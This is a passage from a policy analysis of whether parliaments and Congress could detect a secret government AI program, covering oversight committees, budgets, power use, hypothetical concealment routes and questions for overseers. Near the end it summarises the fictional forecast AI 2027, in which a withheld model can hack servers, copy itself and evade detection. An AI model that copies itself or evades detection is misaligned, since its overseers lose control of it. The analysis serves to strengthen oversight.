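Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, an agency must give the ISC the information it requests unless a minister decides to withhold it. The grounds for withholding it include protecting sources, methods and particular operations. The committee can examine current operations only if the prime minister agrees or the government volunteers the information. The committee could therefore ask what a model cost to train, but it would have no right to know how analysts were currently using it.

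Ministers used this control in 2018, when the ISC ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees after the prime minister refused to let it question the officers involved. The government withheld far more in September 2023, when the Ministry of Defence obtained a court order that barred anyone from revealing either the order itself or a leak of personal details about nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Ministers then set up a secret resettlement program expected to cost £850 million (about $1.1 billion), which is within the estimated cost range of a training run the size of Grok 3's.

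Ministers briefed Labour's defence spokesman, John Healey, who could not tell his colleagues. Nobody told the ISC, which protested after the order ended in July 2025. The judge had granted the order to protect lives but warned that it created a "scrutiny vacuum". An AI program would lack that justification. Still, the case shows that a British government can spend hundreds of millions of pounds without telling the committee Parliament created to oversee such secrets.

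Another gap in the ISC's remit comes from its memorandum of understanding with the prime minister, which lists the bodies the committee oversees. Ministers have not revised the list since 2013, but since 2018 they have moved security work into other departments, including business and education, whose parliamentary committees cannot routinely handle secrets. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to the science department and is not on the list. Ministers could put a secret laboratory under the ISC's oversight by letter, as they did with the National Cyber Force in 2020, or leave it out.

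The dispute over access continued in February 2026, when an MP asked for the ISC to gain the power to summon witnesses and to punish intelligence staff who misled it. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2013 act was designed to give the committee the access it needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). In May the committee finished reviewing 337 documents that the Commons had demanded about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. It accused the government of withholding a vetting file without authority, Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*.

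### A committee short of staff

In 2013 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) had an agreed staff of about 15 and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut that to nine people and £1.425 million, while the bodies the ISC oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The Cabinet Office employs the ISC's staff, although the ISC oversees parts of it. The ISC complained of "continued interference" and said the shortages had at times left it unable to perform its legal duties.

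Scrutiny can be slow. The committee began its inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing in May 2021 and was still working on it in March 2025. In that time, developers released and replaced several generations of frontier models.

Some officials have complained to Recorded Future News that the Intelligence and Security Committee strays into operational matters, and critics have mocked its objection to the MI6 chief's Twitter account. But the government accepted the case for more staff, and the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) confirmed in December that recruitment was under way. More staff would help the committee examine an AI program, but it would also need people who understand chips and training runs, and its annual report says it had no room to hire subject experts.

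MPs may still hear about AI risks when a prime minister wants them to. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham read committee chairs part of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). The letter was about AI companies. If the institute had warned him about a secret government model, he could have kept the warning to himself.

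### A gigawatt in a smaller country

The United Kingdom uses about 35 gigawatts of electricity on average, and the United States about 480. A site drawing one gigawatt around the clock would take 2.9 percent of British demand but only 0.2 percent of American demand. Britain's grid operator would have to plan for it years ahead, and there would be few places to put it. Ministers can restrict what a planning inquiry hears in public on national security grounds, but the new power lines would still be visible.

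The cost would be just as conspicuous. The table uses the earlier estimates for the United States, so British prices could differ.

| AI cost | Billions of dollars | Share of UK agencies' spending, 2024–25 | Share of US NIP plus MIP, requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a company's finished model | 0.05–0.15 | 0.7–2% | 0.04–0.1% |
| Grok 3-sized training run | 0.64–1.5 | 9–22% | 0.5–1.1% |
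| Chips for that run, bought | 6 | 88% | 5% |
| One-gigawatt site, average yearly cost | 8.5 | 125% | 6% |
| One-gigawatt site, purchase price | 38 | 560% | 29% |

The comparison slightly favours the United States, because the US figure includes military intelligence and the British one does not. But the gigawatt site would cost 5.6 times what the three British agencies spend in a year, so no plausible correction would make it fit in their budget. Its price of about £29 billion also exceeds the Ministry of Defence's entire capital budget request for 2026–27, which was £25.5 billion according to Beyond the Vote's *Ministry of Defence Main Estimate Memorandum 2026-27* (2026).

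Britain's public computers are far too small to train a frontier model. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful AI supercomputer when it opened in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each performed like one H100, a training run the size of Grok 3's would take the whole machine nearly seven years.

A secret British program would therefore probably rent an American company's chips or adapt its model, which could be hard to spot. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the public sector depends on a few suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the government has inadequate data on its own digital spending. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* revealed that Amazon would host secret material for the three intelligence agencies under a contract the government had not announced. Industry experts estimated its value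 at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years.

### Australia and Canada

In July 2024, Australia announced its own contract with Amazon for a top secret cloud, costing at least A$2 billion over a decade. It said there would be three data centers but kept their locations secret. Australia also publishes more about its agencies' finances than Britain does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026) gives the country's counterpart to GCHQ its own chapter, with financial statements and an organization chart that names senior officials. The domestic security service also has its own chapter, in the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026). Any Australian legislator could therefore notice a jump in one agency's budget that would be hidden in Britain's combined total.

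In other respects, Australian legislators are no better placed to discover a secret AI program. Their joint committee on intelligence and security reviews the agencies' administration and spending, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations, and ministers can block sensitive evidence. An inspector-general has much stronger powers to examine the agencies but answers mainly to the government.

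The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, Canada's main parliamentary body in this field, is not formally a committee of Parliament. The prime minister chooses its members and can have sensitive material removed from its reports before Parliament sees them. Members hold Top Secret clearances and give up the legal protection they would normally have for revealing secrets in debate. Unlike the ISC, the committee has its own secretariat, which publishes its accounts in *Quarterly Financial Reports*.

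Canada also has an expert review agency outside Parliament, NSIRA, which can review security work in any department. NSIRA planned to spend C$21.0 million in 2026–27, according to its *Future-Oriented Statement of Operations (Unaudited)*. That is about eight times the ISC's 2024–25 budget, though the two do different jobs and Britain has a separate expert watchdog for surveillance powers. NSIRA could review a laboratory hidden in the science department, which would be outside the ISC's list.

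A one-gigawatt site would stand out in Australia or Canada because it would use about 3 percent of Australia's average electricity supply or 1.4 percent of Canada's.

### Eighteen months of secrecy over AUKUS

On 15 September 2021 the leaders of Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Australian officials had been studying the idea for about 18 months, and Britain had been involved for about six. British newspapers later reported that only about ten people in Britain had known the details.

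Australia's Parliament had received one hint in June 2021, when the head of the Defence Department told a Senate committee that officials were planning for the possible failure of an existing contract to buy French submarines. The statement was true but did not identify the alternative. According to Australian press accounts, the Biden administration wanted to know that the Labor opposition would support the deal. Prime Minister Scott Morrison briefed Labor's leaders only the day before the announcement.

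Legislators then learned the rest in stages. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, made a statement to the Commons on 16 September. Australia's treaties committee examined an agreement to share nuclear propulsion secrets that November. The Australian government waited until March 2023 to give a price, A$268 billion to A$368 billion over about three decades. In August 2024 President Biden sent Congress a further agreement, with a letter that mentioned a separate understanding containing "additional related political commitments". The governments did not publish that understanding with the treaty, so Australian legislators learned of it from Biden's letter.

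Britain took longer still to arrange parliamentary oversight of its defence nuclear spending. In June 2026 the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee, appointed by the prime minister, to examine spending on naval reactors, submarines and warheads, according to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026). Until then, Parliament had no committee set up to consider auditors' classified findings on that work.

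AUKUS is good evidence that allied governments can keep an agreement secret for a year or more. It is weaker evidence that they could hide a construction project, because the secret phase involved only meetings and studies. An AI program that used existing chips could be easier to hide than a construction project, since several 100-day training runs would fit within the 18 months that AUKUS stayed secret.

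### Hardware in one country, money in another

Allies could also divide a program between them, and their intelligence agencies already share costs. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years, including £15.5 million toward its listening station at Bude in Cornwall. Britain usually makes such intelligence arrangements through memoranda, which, unlike treaties, the government does not have to put before Parliament.

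If GCHQ paid for part of a secret AI site in the United States, the NSA would have to report its own role to the American intelligence committees. The ISC could see the payment in GCHQ's accounts if it knew to ask. However, the 2013 act treats information from a foreign government as sensitive if that government objects to disclosure, so an American objection could give British ministers a legal reason to withhold the rest from the ISC. The main American reporting rules have no matching exception for allies' secrets, though an agency might try to rely on the due-regard clause.

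If the United States paid for the site and it were in Australia or Canada, the host country's legislators would see construction and power lines but might see no payment in their own budget. Congress's oversight committees should see the payment. Australia's parliament has faced this imbalance over Pine Gap, the joint intelligence base near Alice Springs. In 1999 its treaties committee complained that it had been denied access given to members of the US Congress.

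Britain's financial contribution would probably be small. Even 5 percent of a $38 billion site would cost $1.9 billion, more than the agencies' capital spending in 2024–25. Britain would more likely offer intercepted data, analysts or land. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *MPs and Lords call for more clarity on Government’s plan* highlighted in March 2026 how heavily the country already depends on the United States for intelligence. If GCHQ sent only data and received only answers, there might be no payment for the ISC to question, and members of Congress would be best able to tell British legislators about the program.

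## What Congress would see in four possible programs

A hypothetical aide joins the staff of the House defense appropriations subcommittee in January 2027, with clearance to read the classified annexes. Few people in Congress are better placed to find a secret AI program, because the appropriations committees receive notices about both the Pentagon's special access programs and the intelligence agencies' controlled access programs. The aide will see two budget requests before the end of 2028.

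The four programs below are invented, although the third resembles work that agencies and companies have announced. In each one, officials obey the reporting laws as they interpret them and volunteer nothing more. Concealment fails when an unbriefed legislator learns enough to ask a specific question.

### A new government site

Suppose the Pentagon builds a one-gigawatt AI data center on a military base and runs it with its own staff. The spring 2027 budget has to include the first of three yearly payments of about $12.7 billion each. Officials could not cover that with unspent funds from other programs. Even a reserve like the NRO's in the 1990s, worth about $8 billion today, would cover only a fifth of the total purchase price. A congressional aide reading the justification books would therefore find either a very large new entry or an old one that has grown sharply. If the Pentagon makes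 the site a special access program, the committees also receive a notice 30 days before the program starts. The stated purpose may be a phrase such as "secure computing for national missions".

Other members hear about the site from their home districts. Within months a utility asks state regulators to approve new power lines, and a manufacturer in another district learns that an unnamed buyer has moved ahead of it in the queue for transformers. By the end of 2027 commercial satellite images show foundations and steel, and thousands of builders are driving to the base every morning. The Pentagon doesn't need a zoning hearing to build on federal land, so the first complaint is more likely to be about traffic, turbine noise or electricity bills. When the district's representative asks what is being built, the Pentagon can truthfully answer that it is a data center.

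That would probably happen 6 to 12 months after the first money arrives, before any chips arrive. It would reveal the site's existence and rough size, but the purpose could stay secret much longer, as it largely did at the NSA's center in Utah. The program might have no results to hide by the end of 2028, since large sites have taken 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt.

### A secret run on a company's chips

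In one possible program, an intelligence agency pays an AI company at least $640 million to train a model the size of Grok 3 on machines the company already has.

The aide sees a line with a title like "advanced data services". If the agency creates a new controlled access program or compartment, the committees also receive a notice, perhaps with a code name and a sentence of description. If managers fit the run into an existing compartment, they may send no notice. Constituents don't complain, because the run involves no construction. Averaged over a year, the run uses about 37,000 H100 chips, or 2.6 percent of the computing that Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to hold in 2026. That amount could go unnoticed within the company's ordinary research.

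The public signs are mostly things that stop happening or happen late. The company might release a model later than expected, or lend out a team whose members stop speaking at conferences. Either usually has an ordinary explanation. If the Pentagon ran the program and waived the usual reports, a committee chair could hear the details but be unable to share them with the aide who drafts the chair's questions.

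The program would most likely be exposed by its second budget request, in spring 2028. Leading companies have been tripling or quadrupling their computing budgets every year, and an agency that wanted to keep up would have to ask for $2 billion or more. The aide would want to know why spending on data services had tripled. An agency that did only one training run would not face that question. A leak is possible but less likely. If 500 people knew about the program, Grimes's formula gives a 0.4 percent chance of exposure within two years at his preferred leak rate, and 21 percent at the rate he calculated from the FBI case.

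### A commercial model with secret uses

An agency could also license a commercially available model, train it further on intercepted messages and use it to find weaknesses in foreign networks. The earlier estimate for such a program was $50 million to $150 million a year.

Every member of Congress can know that the model exists and that the company works for the government, and some have probably used the commercial version. The aide can find a service contract in an operations account or, after a 90-day delay, a reseller's name in the spending database. These records don't describe what the adapted version can do.

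Each committee might know only part of the model's purpose, because the CIA and a military command would report their uses of it to different committees. A covert action finding may also describe the operation without mentioning the software, and the appropriations aide may see only the program's cost.

A dispute with the supplier, such as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, could expose the program, as could an accident that leaves traces on someone else's computers. The timing of either is hard to predict. Of the four programs, this one is the easiest to run for years while hiding its purpose and results from most of Congress.

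### A wartime takeover

Suppose war breaks out over Taiwan in the spring of 2027. The president tells the Gang of Eight that the government will combine the leading companies' computing power to train one military model, and asks them to discourage questions. The government hopes to save time, and Berg and Ho thought pooling the country's chips could save a year.

The president would probably rely on the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the act lets a president control how essential materials and services are distributed. By claiming most of the computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project without nationalizing any company. She adds that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

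The aide learns of the takeover from the news. The companies slow or suspend services, and hospitals, banks and software firms in every district call their representatives. Legislators from both parties demanded an explanation when Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, and a takeover would affect far more customers. Within weeks, analysts who track the companies' data centers would have a fair estimate of the takeover's size.

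The eight leaders would know the official purpose and whatever results the president chose to report. Other members would guess that the model was for the war, and many might decide not to ask further, as members did in 1944. A president who wanted real secrecy would take a tenth of the companies' chips instead of most of them and pay from a broad war account. That program would look much like the secret run on a company's chips, but the aide would be less likely to question the bill.

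### Who would know after two years

In the table, cells marked (J) are judgments. The other cells follow from the reporting laws, from public contracts or from the premise of the wartime example. "Leaders" means the few members entitled to the most restricted notice for that kind of program.

| Program | Leaders | Oversight committees | Congress as a whole | First likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
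| New government site, one gigawatt | Existence, size, purpose | Existence, size, and purpose in the agency's words | Existence and rough size (J) | Months 6 to 12: a power request, a satellite picture or a complaint (J) |
| Secret run on a company's chips | Existence, purpose and cost, if the agency gives notice | Existence and cost; results only if they ask (J) | Nothing (J) | Second budget request, if the cost jumps; otherwise not within two years (J) |
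| Commercial model with secret uses | Purpose of any covert action, but perhaps not the model's part in it (J) | Existence and cost of the contract; some uses and few results (J) | That the government uses the company's models | A supplier dispute or an accident, at no predictable time (J) |
| Wartime takeover | Existence, purpose, and results as the president reports them | Existence and size, mostly from the disruption (J) | Existence within days, rough size within weeks (J) | First week of interrupted service (J) |

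The least certain judgment is that Congress as a whole would know nothing about a secret run on a company's chips, because a reporter with one good document could prove it wrong. The most certain is that a gigawatt site would become known. If officials illegally sent no notice, the committees might never learn of the company run, but a government site would still need its $12.7 billion a year.

### Does scale make secrecy impossible?

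In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a state probably could not hide a project to build superintelligence from its rivals. They worry that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that detected the project would have reason to attack before it was finished. Secrecy would remove this danger, but they think it is "likely impossible given the scale required", because a rival could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the activity of researchers.

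They mainly have China in mind as the rival. They also expect a race to take place in secret, without public input, so they do not assume that voters or legislators have debated a project just because Beijing can see it. During the Manhattan Project, Moscow's spies knew far more about the bomb than most of Congress did.

All four of Katzke and Futerman's signs would appear at the government site. Three of them would be nearly useless for detecting the company run, because the buildings, the power supply and most of the chips were already there. The researchers would also reveal little if they kept their old jobs and desks. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge part of this in a footnote. Their argument assumes that the project needs the very largest data centers, and they say that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient methods, could change that. Private companies also now own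 the largest sites, so finding one no longer suggests a government project.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reach a similar conclusion after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they favor serious preparation for a national project. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officials to Energy Department staff, agreed that the project's energy footprint would be too large to hide from adversaries. The intelligence specialists said that splitting the project among several states would not help because the links between sites would be too vulnerable.

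They also insist on a new building, because teams studying the question had provisionally concluded that an existing data center could not be made secure enough. This requirement is why their project is so visible. An agency that accepted a company's ordinary security could use the company's existing chips and hide the work from Congress much more easily, but it would run a greater risk that China would steal the model.

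Congress would have to approve any major government funding for their plan, but several of its details would make the aide's job harder. They recommend "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of a fiscal year, and admit that Congress gives up some of its power over a budget by granting it. If the program did not need to make a second request, the aide would lose the best occasion for questions. They prefer remote sites, partly to avoid town records and freedom-of-information requests that could reveal sensitive details. They would also replace slow government clearances with private background checks, which would leave fewer official records of who had joined.

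Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, because the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They would let private investors fund the models and earn a return on some of them, while the government paid for security, oversight and keeping the AI under control. A legislator who looked only at the appropriation would then badly underestimate the project's size.

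*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes a project that is only partly secret, though it is often read as a fully secret one. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge through something like its contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, but Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He compares this to early 2020, when almost nobody seemed to take Covid seriously and then, within a few weeks, Congress approved trillions.

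He observes in a note that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Every member would therefore know that the project existed and roughly what it cost, while the research stayed secret. That is plausible, but a law passed in a panic could give members little more than a total, as the $40 billion appropriation after the September 11 attacks did. Senate confirmation would help more, because senators could question a named official in an open hearing before the work began.

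### Systems that only insiders have seen

A different argument is that the danger lies in what companies keep secret. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, follows a company called OpenBrain that builds the biggest data centers in the world. Outsiders can see the buildings and use the latest public model, which took 10^27 FLOP to train, while the company prepares to train one with ten times as much. It later withholds a model that could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know everything that model can do, and the list includes no legislators.

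The story is not evidence, but it describes a program that would not appear in the budget process, because investors pay for the model and the officials only know about it. The reporting laws would clearly apply only once an agency directed the work or used the result, and by then the company could have finished training.

Harris and Harris heard complaints of this kind about real companies. A former researcher told them that the laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. Others said that company policy teams filtered what officials heard. One researcher feared that, as AI took over more of the research, a single executive might eventually control the most advanced work. Most of these sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris were arguing for closer government involvement, so their account probably emphasizes the worst cases.

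The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence, because legislators were trying to find out what had happened. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days, had not released the relevant logs and had left significant questions unanswered. The signers called for hearings and a full investigation. Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the company on 31 July to ask how it could better secure the environments where it develops and tests models. Both letters followed a public admission by a private company. If the same thing happened inside an agency, the logs would probably be classified, and most members would not know there was anything to request.

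Dean Ball, whom OpenAI recently hired, worries that the evaluation of frontier models is moving from civilian standards bodies to national security agencies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). He argues that in agencies that large and secretive, the line between regulator and customer can blur. This matters most to the aide when an agency secretly adapts a commercial model, because the only experts who had tested the adapted version might work for the agency that wanted to use it.

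### Questions that would separate the programs

An aide cannot ask about a program by name without knowing it exists, so a committee could send the same written questions to every agency and major AI contractor each year. The questions should refer to chips and computing rather than "AI programs", because agencies have interpreted words like "program" narrowly in the past.

1. *How much computing has any project that you direct or pay for used in the past 12 months, wherever the chips are?* The answers would differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Adapting and running a commercial model, as in the earlier example, takes at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The secret run takes 4 × 10^26. A finished gigawatt site with 700,000 H100s working at 35 percent of their top speed could perform almost 8 × 10^27, and the largest wartime project might reach 2 × 10^29. Dollars are a worse guide.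 In its first weeks, a takeover might have cost the Treasury almost nothing.

2. *Who owns the chips, and who employs the people operating them?* This separates a government site from the other three programs. It would also catch a project that private investors had largely paid for.

3. *Did you train a new model or adapt an existing one, and which one?* An agency that has adapted a commercial model can name the product it started from. A secret model trained from scratch has no public counterpart, so the committee would know that it could not rely on any published safety report.

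4. *Whose work did you delay or displace, and under what legal authority?* A takeover would produce a long list and an emergency statute. A secret run on rented chips might produce a short list, or none if the company had spare capacity. Either answer would be easier to check than a statement of purpose, because the companies have schedules that show which jobs they moved.

5. *What new abilities have your tests found, and how much did computing grow between tests?* Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time "effective compute" doubled. That measure counts better methods as well as more computing. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Between models the size of GPT-4 and Grok 3, counting only the extra computing, the OpenAI rule would trigger four rounds of tests, the Anthropic rule two and the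 DeepMind rule one. A committee that accepted the loosest rule could miss most of the story.

6. *Which members of Congress have you told about work that you left out of these answers?* An official may refuse to answer in front of the full committee. The chair and ranking member can then ask again in private, and compare the reply with what they have already heard.

The committee should put the fifth question to researchers as well as to executives and agency heads. Harris and Harris recommend that whoever oversees a national project talk to its technical staff directly and constantly, and protect those who disagree with their managers. Contractors now have instructions to tell the White House about such questions, so researchers might say less to a committee if they expected their employer to report the conversation.
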